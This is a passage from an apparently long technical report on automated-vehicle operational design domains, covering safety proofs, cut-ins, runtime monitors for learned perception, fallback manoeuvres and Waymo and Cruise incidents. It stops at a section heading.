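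Whole-system guarantees for learned perception have therefore required a single manoeuvre, a fixed scene and at most a couple of varying conditions. Even then, the landing proof succeeded only after the algorithm removed some light conditions. The highway proof allowed other cars to move, but its assumption about them failed in half the simulations. Line 14 carries passengers every day under a much broader guarantee because its doors and signalling enforce most of what the proof assumes, whereas nothing on a highway enforces the gap another driver leaves when cutting in.

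## Do the boundaries keep out interactions that nobody modelled?

Some boundaries do, depending on how designers exclude a thing. They can put up a barrier, such as platform doors on a metro line or a fence along a mine's haul road. They can keep the vehicle away from certain places or times, for example by routing it around school zones or parking it when snow is likely. Or they can assume that something won't happen, such as someone cutting in too close. Barriers and restrictions on place or time change what the vehicle can meet, but an assumption changes only what the proof covers.

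| Exclusion | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier | platform doors, fenced haul road | anyone with permission to enter; anyone at all if the barrier fails |
| Place or time | no school zones, no driving in snow | children on other streets; snow that starts during a trip |
| Assumption | nobody cuts in too close | every driver who does |

Designers could try to turn an assumption into a boundary by writing it into the ODD. SAE's definition lets an ODD require the absence of certain traffic characteristics, so "no cut-ins closer than 30 metres" could be one of its conditions. A close cut-in would then count as leaving the domain instead of violating an assumption inside it. This moves probability from p₂ to p₃ without changing the sum. The vehicle also gets no warning that it is about to leave the domain, because the other car is already in front by the time the vehicle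 detects the cut-in.

### A cut-in that the proof discards

The automated car in the braking proof travels at 100 km/h on a dry motorway and needs 77 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s². If another car at the same speed cuts in 20 metres ahead and brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 48 metres. That leaves the automated car 68 metres, nine fewer than it needs.

The proof by Selvaraj and colleagues assumes that every critical position is at least the braking distance away. Here the critical position is closer, so the logic discards the run and the theorem implies nothing about whether this cut-in is safe.

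The outcome on the road depends on the other driver. If the newcomer brakes at once, the automated car hits it at about 34 km/h, even with an instant response. If the newcomer keeps its speed, the safety controller brakes, and within about a third of a second the automated car has slowed enough that it can again stop behind the newcomer. Most drivers who cut in probably don't brake that soon, so the controller should usually prevent a collision, but this is a guess about drivers that the proof doesn't support.

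The ODD doesn't exclude the cut-in either, because the road type, weather and speed are all within its limits. Restricting the ODD to motorways excludes pedestrians and oncoming traffic, but it still includes drivers changing lanes at 100 km/h.

A lower speed cap wouldn't stop drivers cutting in, but it would make the assumption easier to satisfy by reducing the gap the automated car needs. If both cars travel at 83 km/h or less, 20 metres is enough for the automated car to stop behind the other, ignoring reaction time. For a cut-in at 10 metres, the limit is about 59 km/h. Some drivers will still leave less room than the automated car needs.

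### What a geofence leaves in

Cut-ins are at least a well-known problem. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists what the two had found relevant in a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, and much of it is stranger than cut-ins. When Koopman announced the paper, he said that making validation tractable takes far more than "geo-fencing", or confining a vehicle to a mapped area.

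Their lists include funeral processions, parades, street dining, civilians directing traffic and police pulling the vehicle over. Restricting the vehicle to a city district doesn't exclude any of these. It also doesn't exclude people who cross the road defiantly, attack the vehicle or put chairs in the street to reserve a parking space, or people who can't follow the rules, such as small children. Traffic rules within the district can also change temporarily, for example during a hurricane evacuation.

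Koopman and Fratrik arrange such factors along four axes: the ODD, objects and events, the vehicle's manoeuvres, and faults. Developers have to consider every combination across the axes, and either declare it out of scope or make sure the vehicle handles it. Handling each factor separately isn't enough, because combinations can produce dangers of their own. A vehicle might cope with a funeral procession and with a civilian directing traffic, yet fail when a mourner waves it through a red light.

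They also warn against dismissing combinations as unlikely. Suppose one vehicle meets some odd event once in 100,000 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, will meet it about every ten days.

The lists come from experience, so they are good evidence of variety, but they don't show how often each item occurs. Koopman and Fratrik concede that many vehicles with limited ODDs will not encounter some of the items. A fenced mine road, for example, has no parades. Their argument is therefore strong against relying on a geofence around a busy district, but much weaker against relying on a physical barrier.

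### Covering any behaviour within bounds

One reply is that a proof doesn't need Koopman and Fratrik's list. The theorem by Selvaraj and colleagues holds for any critical position at or beyond the braking distance, whatever makes that position critical. Their model has no entry for cows or parking chairs and doesn't need one, because the vehicle only has to stop before reaching them. This is a good reply for collisions with things ahead, because much of the list reduces to a position and a speed.

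It helps less when the vehicle has to understand what somebody wants. A car could satisfy the theorem while ignoring a police officer's order to pull over.

The bounds may also be false. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, give several examples besides cut-ins. The car in front might hit a fallen boulder, slide backwards down an icy hill, or swerve to reveal a much slower car just ahead. Owners can also fit better brakes or tyres, so a designer can't be sure of every car's braking limit.

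If designers widen the bounds to include everything, they can no longer prove that the car is safe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars, which can do nothing to guarantee that none of them will hit it. They add that any highway with more than two lanes will lead to this situation sooner or later, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay parked. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to their method, states more generally that nobody can ensure future safety without assuming something about how other vehicles behave.

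That method, usually called RSS, gives a weaker guarantee. A car that follows its rules should never cause an accident, and if everybody follows them, there should be no accidents. Each rule pairs a condition, such as a minimum gap, with a response, such as braking. According to *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), the proof shows that the response avoids a collision if the car begins it while the condition is true. Another driver can make the condition false instantly by cutting in. RSS requires the car to compensate for other people's reasonable mistakes. If it can't, the driver who cut in is at fault, but people in either car may still be hurt.

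Even when a theorem holds within its bounds, those bounds can require very long gaps between cars. Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap that RSS requires between two cars travelling at 90 km/h if the follower takes half a second to respond. It is 40.5 metres if the leader can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the follower at no less than 0.6 g. If the follower might be on ice and the leader might stop dead, the gap is 727 metres. Allowing five metres for each car, a lane would carry about 2,000 cars an hour with the shorter gap and 120 with the longer one. Other drivers would also move into the longer gap almost at once, so the extra caution would lead to more cut-ins.

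Koopman and colleagues propose splitting the domain into "micro-ODDs", such as a flat, dry, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph (about 88 km/h) or a hill with patches of ice. Each micro-ODD has its own guarantee, as in a reactive contract, so the car keeps a very large gap only where it might need one. However, the car has to pick the right micro-ODD.

This works well for gradient, which the car can look up on a map, and fairly well for friction, which it can test now and then with its brakes. Other road users' intentions are harder to detect. A ball rolling into the street is a good reason to switch to a micro-ODD that accounts for children, but many drivers give no sign before they cut in.

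### Reasonably foreseeable behaviour

In its standard IEEE 2846, the engineering association IEEE has tried to settle which assumptions developers must make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. IEEE (2022) defines this as behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". For seven common situations, the standard lists the quantities for which developers must assume a limit, but developers choose the values. For a vehicle ahead, the quantity is how hard it can brake. For one alongside, the quantities include its sideways speed and its driver's response time.

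This is useful because an assessor can ask for each value and the reason for it. But none of the seven situations is a cut-in, and in the closest one, the vehicle alongside stays in its path. IEEE's *Overview of 2023 Projects* (2023) announced an amendment to add lane changes and merging lanes, due in early 2024. The approved draft went on sale in May 2026, according to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). IEEE excludes perception and prediction errors from the standard's scope and warns that following the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

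An assumption can be useless if its value is set too high or too low. In studies that IEEE reviewed, a pedestrian's maximum speed ranged from 1.8 m/s for walking in a laboratory to 12.4 m/s for running, roughly the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A car that allowed for 12.4 m/s could hardly drive past a pavement. UN Regulation 157 uses 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s, which is too slow to cover joggers.

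Developers can also take the values from recordings. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, used almost three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen and set each limit at the largest value they observed. The maximum sideways speed was zero for cyclists beside the car and 0.31 m/s for other cars, which would need about 11 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane at that speed. These figures are reasonable for the situation, since those cars were all oncoming and it covers only road users who stay in their paths. But they would be far too low as limits on what a driver or cyclist might do.

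The largest value in a sample is an optimistic limit. If the cases are independent, the chance that the next one exceeds the largest of n is 1 in n + 1. Certad and colleagues had 73 cases of cyclists alongside, so the chance would be about 1 in 74, and a car in a city might pass that many cyclists in a day. They had 4,416 cases of pedestrians, for which the chance would still be about 1 in 4,400.

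### Counting losses instead of causes

Safety engineers can list losses instead of causes, as the risk norm in the safety argument by Gyllenhammar and colleagues does. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) proposed this kind of norm. It classifies incidents by who is involved and, for collisions, by impact speed, so that every conceivable incident falls into exactly one class. Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe a general class for all "other" losses. For each level of harm, the combined contributions from all classes must stay within the norm's limit.

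Suppose the norm allows ten moderate injuries in 100 million hours, and all other classes together account for seven. That leaves three for low-speed collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. If 30% of these collisions cause a moderate injury, the fleet may have at most ten of them in that time. A collision with a mourner in a funeral procession counts towards the limit even if the developers never thought of funeral processions.

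This makes the requirements complete, but setting a limit doesn't show that the vehicle meets it. Developers still have to estimate how often each class of loss will occur, and an estimate based only on known causes will miss losses from any others. Warg and colleagues acknowledge that much of the complexity only moves to the design stage. Gyllenhammar and colleagues recommend using crash statistics, which include causes that no engineer listed, provided human drivers have already encountered them. They accept that some rare events have not happened yet.

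The domain affects the calculation through exposure, which is how often encounters occur. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) calculates the permitted chance of a collision in one encounter by dividing the average time between encounters by the average time allowed between collisions. Suppose the norm allows one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million hours. A vehicle that meets a pedestrian every ten hours may then collide in one encounter in 10 million, while a vehicle that meets one every six minutes may collide in only one in a billion.

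A vehicle designed for a quieter domain is therefore allowed to be less reliable. But if pedestrians are ten times as common as the developers thought, the vehicle can meet its specification and still hit ten times the acceptable number of people.

*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that exposure can depend heavily on the system's own strategic decisions, so it isn't a fixed property of the road either. On the same motorway, for instance, a car that leaves long gaps will meet more cut-ins than one that follows closely.

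### Watching a small domain

Developers can also observe a small domain until surprises become rare. This is probably the best reply to Koopman and Fratrik for a fixed route. A shuttle that repeats the same two-kilometre loop 5,000 times will have encountered most of the delivery vans and school outings that use it.

By a standard estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, the chance that the next trip brings a new kind of event is about the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the number of trips. If ten kinds have each occurred once in 5,000 trips, the chance is about 1 in 500. The same number of trips spread across a city would probably produce more one-off events, and so a higher estimate.

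As with surveillance after approval, rare disasters take a long time to observe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that showing a rate of one fatal accident in a billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that the driving would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A small domain makes this harder because fewer vehicles fit into it. One shuttle running 12 hours a day would need almost 230 years to reach even a million hours.

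Past observations also lose their value when the domain changes. A new school might open along the route, or people who learn that the shuttle always stops might start stepping out in front of it. Developers may also have overlooked things from the start. Ryan and McDermid (2024) note in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* that the description of the domain rests on human understanding and shapes what data developers collect. If the description omits the delivery gate, nobody may think to record what comes through it.

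Koopman and colleagues suggest starting slowly and relaxing the limits one set of conditions at a time. At 20 km/h, a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about three metres, and collisions with pedestrians are seldom fatal. The low speed makes surprises less harmful while developers learn about them, though it doesn't make them rarer.

### Many automated vehicles in one place

A company that confines its service to a small area also concentrates its own vehicles there. If 50 vehicles operate in 10 square kilometres instead of 100, each will meet the others roughly ten times as often. Narrowing the domain can therefore increase interactions between the company's vehicles, which a proof about a single vehicle is likely to leave out.

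Identical vehicles should collide with one another less often. RSS is meant to guarantee no accidents when everybody follows its rules, and the proof by Bozga and Sifakis assumes that all vehicles follow the same policies. But Koopman and colleagues describe how cars that follow the rules can still collide in a steep valley with ice near the bottom. The leading car slides down, up the far side and back again, and hits the car behind, which has left a large gap but can't stop on the ice either.

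Blockages are a more likely problem, because identical vehicles tend to stop for the same reasons. Suppose two vehicles would block a street if both stopped there, and each spends ten minutes stationary in its lane per 1,000 hours of driving. If they stop independently, both are stationary at once for about one hour in 36 million. If every stop has a cause that affects both, such as a failed traffic light or a lost data link, both are stationary for one hour in 6,000. An ambulance then can't get through, even though each vehicle has come to a safe stop as its contract requires.

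The catch-all approach may miss this too. Warg and colleagues suspect that they can treat an incident with more than two parties as the sum of several one-to-one incidents. The blocked ambulance is a counterexample, since neither vehicle alone would have blocked it.

An operator has more control over these interactions than over a stranger cutting in. It can limit how many of its vehicles use a street at once, which restricts where they can drive and changes what each one can encounter, but it can't limit a competitor's vehicles there.

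## How does a system stay inside its domain?

The way to keep a vehicle inside its domain depends on who or what controls each condition. *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* (Gyllenhammar, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) sets out four generic strategies. Warg (2020) summarises them in *ESPLANADE*, the final report of the Swedish project that produced the paper.

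### Four ways to prevent an exit

| Strategy | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build the limit into the vehicle | the software never drives faster than 60 km/h | the speedometer reads too low |
| Check before taking control | a shuttle sets off only if the forecast is dry | it rains anyway |
| Fix the condition in advance | the map contains only roads without steep hills | the map is out of date |
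| Measure while driving | a camera looks for lane markings | the camera mistakes a tar seam for a marking |

The speed cap is Warg's own example. It needs no trigger during the trip, because the feature simply never goes faster.

A check before departure is less useful on a longer trip. If a car meets rain on average once every 20 hours, a 12-minute trip that starts dry has about a 1% chance of running into rain, and a four-hour trip has about an 18% chance. Maps go out of date more slowly than weather checks, but they may show new roadworks days late.

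Designers have some choice of strategy. A shuttle operator who locks the delivery gate during service hours doesn't need a sensor to detect vans. Measuring while driving is the most demanding of the four strategies, because it needs a reliable sensor for each condition and a plan for when that condition stops holding. On a public road, though, it is often the only way to deal with rain, new roadworks and worn lane markings.

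### Shrinking the domain when a sensor fails

If a car loses its long-range radar on a dry motorway, its surroundings haven't changed, but its safety case assumed that the radar worked. Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018), in *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction*, propose shrinking the permitted domain to what the damaged car can still handle, so that it doesn't always have to stop. They call this smaller domain a restricted operational domain.

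*Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring* (Nolte, Jatzkowski et al., 2020) describes an architecture in which one layer of software drives the car and another supervises it. In the supervising layer, health monitors report faults to a manager, which works out the current restrictions. Another monitor checks whether the car is within them, and a supervisor selects a mode of operation, such as an emergency manoeuvre.

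The braking formula from the safety proof can illustrate such a restriction. Suppose a fault cuts the car's detection range from 100 metres to 50. With the same braking rates as before, its highest safe speed falls from 111 to 78 km/h on a dry road and from 70 to 49 km/h on a slippery one.

If the car is doing 100 km/h on a dry road when the fault occurs, it is already outside its new domain. It has to brake for about 1.2 seconds, over 30 metres, to get back in. During that time an obstacle could come into view too close to avoid. No monitor can prevent this kind of exit, because the fault lowers the domain's speed limit below the car's current speed.

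Spare capacity helps a system stay inside its domain. In slides on an adaptive ODD, Mut of the German Aerospace Center distinguishes what a system can do safely, which its developer determines, from the ODD, which a third party controls. In one example, the system can safely use braking forces up to 3 kN but the ODD includes only forces up to 2 kN. A fault that lowered the system's limit to 2.5 kN would leave the whole ODD usable.

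Colwell's University of Waterloo thesis, *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, presents a working implementation as a proof of concept. Nolte and colleagues note that the 2018 paper left for later how the driving software should use the monitoring results. They also argue that a car needs a separate, faster fallback, since decisions about how to drive can take seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 56 metres in two seconds.

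The equipment a car needs after a fault depends on what it has to do next. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) distinguishes continuing in a degraded mode from only coming to a stop. A car that must reach its destination needs enough sensors to keep working for the rest of the trip, while one that only has to stop needs them for a few seconds.

### From detection to standstill

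Warg describes how an automated truck on a highway handles the end of its ODD. The system takes over from the driver only after checking that it can, and then continually checks that the truck is inside the ODD and will stay there. As in Regulation 157, it asks the driver to take over when the truck is about to leave the ODD. If the driver doesn't, the truck brakes to a stop in its lane.

The handover has its own hazards. The driver may think the system is driving when it isn't, or the other way round. Either may receive control without being ready for it. The handover can also get stuck halfway for so long that neither is driving properly. Warg's project proposed going through a handover step by step and tracing which human errors and component failures could cause each hazard.

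If the handover fails, the truck's minimal risk condition is a standstill. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the risk in a minimal risk condition may still be unacceptable. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it, and concluded that this fallback could be unsafe.

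In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) argue for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions to suit different faults. For instance, a truck with all its sensors might drive to the next rest area, one with a failing camera might pull onto the hard shoulder, and one that can no longer detect anything can only stop where it is.

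Detecting the boundary, warning the driver and stopping all take room. Suppose the truck is travelling at 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, towards roadworks that its ODD excludes. The system needs one second to recognise them, gives the driver ten seconds to respond, and then brakes at 3 m/s². The distance it needs is

22.2 × (1 + 10) + 22.2² / (2 × 3) ≈ 244 + 82 = 326 metres

If the truck's sensors can't detect roadworks more than 150 metres away, the truck has to start braking about three seconds after the roadworks come into range. Recognising them takes one of those seconds, which leaves the driver two to take over. The designers could lower the speed, skip the handover or get the information from another source. CEDR, the association of European road authorities, considers information from beyond the sensors' line of sight relevant to anticipating conditions in time, and says road authorities currently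 help automated vehicles most by supplying it.

Rain is harder to handle this way because it can start wherever the truck is. The whole sequence above takes about 18 seconds. If the ODD allows up to 5 mm of rain an hour, and rain can strengthen by 0.2 mm an hour every second, the system has to start the handover at about 1.3 mm an hour, so the truck stops for much of the rain that its ODD permits.

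SAE's taxonomy is less strict about staying inside the ODD. According to Brettin and colleagues, it allows a system to operate briefly outside its ODD after a sudden change, such as bad weather or obscured lane lines, without necessarily counting this as an exit. This is sensible in practice, but a proof covers that period only if its assumptions still hold.

Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023), in *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, built a monitor and fallback for a parcel delivery vehicle and tested them on a model car and a full-size one. The monitor uses the speed and steering angle to calculate a zone around the vehicle based on its braking path. If lidar detects an obstacle in that zone, or the camera image isn't sharp enough, the monitor can trigger an emergency stop. Only a human safety driver can then release the brakes.

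The vehicle also has a limited mode, with a lower speed and a smaller zone, which a remote driver has to request and supervise. A sharp image of a snow-covered street would pass the camera check. The original design included a second monitor to detect untested situations, but the project did not implement it.

### Leaving without noticing

Brettin and colleagues describe three things that can happen when an automated vehicle reaches the edge of its ODD. It may hand over to a remote operator as planned, or it may detect the edge and start its fallback. If it doesn't detect the edge, it keeps driving outside its ODD.

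In this last case, the vehicle may at first keep to its lane and avoid other cars as well as before. But nobody has shown that it can still reach a minimal risk condition if a component then fails. Brettin and colleagues call its state undefined, and say that whether it stops safely could depend on luck. In the terminology they use, the vehicle is "fail-unsafe", meaning that it can't maintain a safe state when a fault occurs.

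A vehicle near the edge of its domain might cross the boundary many times without detecting any of the crossings. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a domain that requires humidity below 90% on a day when humidity hovers around that figure. Engineers often handle repeated crossings by using two thresholds. For example, a vehicle might leave automated mode at 88% and return to it only below 80%. But this works only if the humidity sensor is accurate.

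Undetected exits from the domain can matter more than failed stops. In the earlier example, the vehicle left its domain on one trip in 20 and failed to stop safely on one in 200,000. If its monitor also misses one exit in 100, the vehicle keeps driving outside its domain on one trip in 2,000. Improving the fallback doesn't change that figure, because on those trips the vehicle never starts it.

Remote operators can knowingly create the same problem. Suppose an automated car reaches roadworks outside its ODD and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection fails halfway, the car has to stop by itself among the construction workers, in conditions its driving system was not designed for. German law also requires an autonomous vehicle to put itself into a minimal-risk state when it reaches the limits of its domain, so Brettin and colleagues find it unclear whether the car is allowed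 to continue with a remote operator's help.

One proposal would allow remote driving only where a separate, purpose-built system could bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition without the connection. Losing the connection would then not leave the car in an undefined state. The drawback is that remote operators can no longer take the car anywhere they like. The separate system must also handle places that were too difficult for the automated driving system, although it only has to stop the car there.

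### The boundary a network learns

A neural network also has limits that come from its training data, and these may be quite different from the boundary that designers wrote down. Ryan and McDermid show a photograph of street art on a building that the object detector YOLOv5 labelled as a bus. An ODD for city streets in dry daylight would include that building, and the designers would have no reason to exclude it, since a person could tell it from a bus.

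Ryan and McDermid argue that adding more detail to the written ODD doesn't fix this mismatch and may give false confidence. Designers limit fog and rain because people find them difficult, but a network won't necessarily perform poorly in the same conditions. At some sun angles, for example, the landing aircraft described earlier performed better in dim light than in nearly normal light.

Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, draw the mismatch as nested regions. W is everything the system could encounter. C is the ODD, which lies inside W. M is the part of C that the model has learned to represent. B is the set of gaps inside M where the model makes errors because of its structure or training.

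The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside C, so it is outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images may be inside C but outside M. A sign that the network failed to learn because of its training settings falls in B. A monitor that compares current conditions with the ODD could in principle detect that the car is in China, but on a European road it would raise no alarm for the rare sign or the unlearned one.

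Developers can try to move the written boundary towards the learned one. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) do this for automated valet parking by training a decision tree on simulated drives to find the conditions in which the system stays safe. One rule, which a designer would be unlikely to guess, excludes vehicle lighting brighter than about 60 lux when the sun is very low.

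The rule might reflect glare or an accident of the simulations. The published rules also contradict one another. In dim light with the sun higher, one rule puts any car above 44 km/h outside the domain, while another puts a car above 57 km/h in dry weather inside it. So someone has to check the rules before a vehicle relies on them, for example with a solver like the one used for the parking assistant.

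Ryan and McDermid propose going further by probing the network itself to map where it works, though they say they are unsure how feasible this is. The map would have to describe the network's gaps in terms a safety engineer can use, such as weather or types of object, but a gap may not correspond to any such term.

### How well monitors work

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) tests three kinds of monitor on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check whether it is inside the ODD. The second, an out-of-distribution detector, rejects images unlike the training data. It compares four properties of each image, such as brightness and the number of edges, with their usual ranges. The third, which the paper calls an out-of-model-scope monitor,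 rejects a result if the network's internal activity looks unlike its activity during correct detections.

They used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the network's training data. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported a false one or located it too inaccurately. The first two columns of figures are percentages of all images. The last column, calculated from their results, is the share of errors among the images that the monitors accepted.

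| Monitors in use | Errors let through | Good images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors cuts the number of errors let through by about half. But the monitors also wrongly reject 31% of the images, and an image they accept is only slightly more trustworthy than an unchecked one. Errors make up 17.7% of the accepted images, compared with 20.2% if the same number of images had been rejected at random.

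This is a little unfair to the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the conditions the designers are prepared to vouch for, even if the network works outside them. Dario and colleagues also chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types. Still, they conclude that the monitors reject too many good images to be used in safety-critical systems.

The ODD monitor could check only part of the ODD. The written ODD requires clear daylight and no fog, but the dataset has no weather records, so the monitor would accept a foggy image if the aircraft was in a permitted position. Before training, Dario and colleagues removed the images that fell outside the permitted positions and attitudes, which left 7,868 of the 12,212 training images.

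They then tested the other two monitors on test images corrupted with blur, fog, noise and extra brightness, which the ODD monitor can't detect. The out-of-distribution detector did very well on some corruptions, such as heavy defocus blur, where it rejected every image and the network was wrong 62% of the time. But it also rejected nearly every image with even slight noise, although the network was still right on about 68% of them.

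The detector did much worse on images with a moderate blur that imitates frosted glass. The network made errors on 38.6% of these images. The detector and the out-of-model-scope monitor each missed about 85% of those errors, and together they missed 71%. On images with heavy noise, the out-of-model-scope monitor alone missed 94% of the errors.

These figures are for single images, and an aircraft takes many during a landing. A system could ignore an occasional rejected image and rely on the next one. But frost on the lens affects every image until it melts, so a long sequence gives the monitor little extra chance of detecting it.

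### Monitors need domains too

An out-of-distribution detector also learns from examples, so it has limits too. The one in the runway test works for heavy defocus blur but not for moderate frosted blur. To rely on it, the designers would have to show that the aircraft only encounters images on which the detector works. A second detector to check this would need its own domain, and so on.

The regress stops at a monitor that engineers can verify without relying on what it has learned from examples. Dario and colleagues note that most ODD monitors check fixed rules, so engineers can verify and certify them. A thermometer or a wheel-speed sensor has limits too, but its maker can measure them and list them in a data sheet. Such monitors work well for speed, temperature and position, but they can't detect that a network is about to mistake a painted wall for a bus, because nobody knows which measurement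 would reveal it.

Designers can therefore choose a simple monitor that they can verify but that misses many of the network's errors, or a learned one that may catch more but fails in ways that are hard to predict. Using both helps only to the extent that they fail in different circumstances. Ryan and McDermid warn that retraining the network can also change where its gaps are. After each update, developers may have to rebuild a monitor designed around the old gaps.

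## What do deployed vehicles show about their domains?

Most of the failures that led US authorities to act against Waymo in 2025 and 2026 happened inside its operational design domain. The cars were on permitted roads in permitted weather, and the failures involved school buses, flooded lanes or rows of cones. Most of the evidence comes from Waymo because it runs the country's largest robotaxi service and has to report safety defects to NHTSA.

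| Incident | Inside the domain? | Could a narrower domain have excluded it? | Did the system notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses, 2025–26 | yes | mostly, by not driving at school travel times | it slowed or stopped for the bus, then drove on |
| Power cut stalls Waymo cars, San Francisco, December 2025 | yes | not in advance | cars recognised the dark traffic lights but waited for remote help |
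| Waymo car hits a child, Santa Monica, January 2026 | yes | yes, by avoiding streets near schools at drop-off time | the child ran out from behind a parked car |
| Waymo car enters a flooded road, April 2026 | yes | yes, and Waymo did this the same day | yes, but it only slowed down |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes, April–November 2026 | yes | yes, by staying off freeways | not always |
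| Tesla on Autopilot hits a crossing lorry, Florida, 2019 | no | it already did, on paper | no |

The "yes" entries in the second column are based on the assumption that the limits in Waymo's California statement also apply in other states. Waymo's recall reports don't describe any of these cars leaving the domain.

### School buses

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In August 2025 the company released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on to clear the way. Waymo gave this explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall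 Report 25E084* (2025), which it wrote itself, as manufacturers do for every such report.

Predictions of other road users are part of the environment model, so the second premise, that the assumptions hold throughout the domain, failed here. Gyllenhammar and colleagues ask developers to re-evaluate their models whenever the ODD changes. In this case the model changed while the ODD stayed the same, so a monitor comparing current conditions with the ODD would not have detected the problem.

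Waymo found the problem by monitoring its fleet. The first known case occurred on 22 September, soon after the release reached most cars. Engineers identified the cause in October, while investigating a rise in such events, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. In those eight weeks, the cars received 12 traffic citations for this behaviour but hit nobody.

The school district in Austin, Texas, wanted a narrower domain instead. On 20 November it asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Those periods total more than eight hours a day and include both rush hours. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it had complied (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).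 Waymo refused to suspend service because it believed its update was sufficient and its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported.

The next documented case had a different cause. At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a bus that was loading children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

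Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus, so Waymo's comparison with human drivers has some basis. But the district's restriction would have kept the Waymo car off that street at that hour, whatever caused the mistake, whereas the November update removed only one of several causes.

NHTSA now doubts that the update worked. In November 2026 it opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the fix. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That is encouraging, although schools were on holiday for much of the summer.

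### When stopping causes the problem

A power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they got through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the cars occasionally sent requests to remote assistants to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the gridlock.

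Queues like this can form abruptly. Suppose remote assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If 15 arrive each minute, cars hardly wait. If 25 arrive each minute, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after an hour 300 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. A test of one car at one dark junction would not reveal this delay.

Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others and that such a jam is hard to clear if the company treats each vehicle as independent. This is the common-cause blockage described earlier.

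Limiting the ODD to streets with working traffic lights wouldn't have prevented the disruption during the power cut. Every Waymo car in the affected area would have left its domain at once, and if each had stopped where it was, the result would have been much the same. Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company later updated the software to give cars more information about regional power cuts.

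A fallback can also injure someone directly. Pulling over is usually a safer minimal risk condition than stopping in a traffic lane, but not when someone is under the vehicle. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about six metres.

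No limit on weather or road type would have ruled out that collision unless it kept the car away from pedestrians, though a slower car would have done less harm. Cruise later lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly.

### A child behind a parked car

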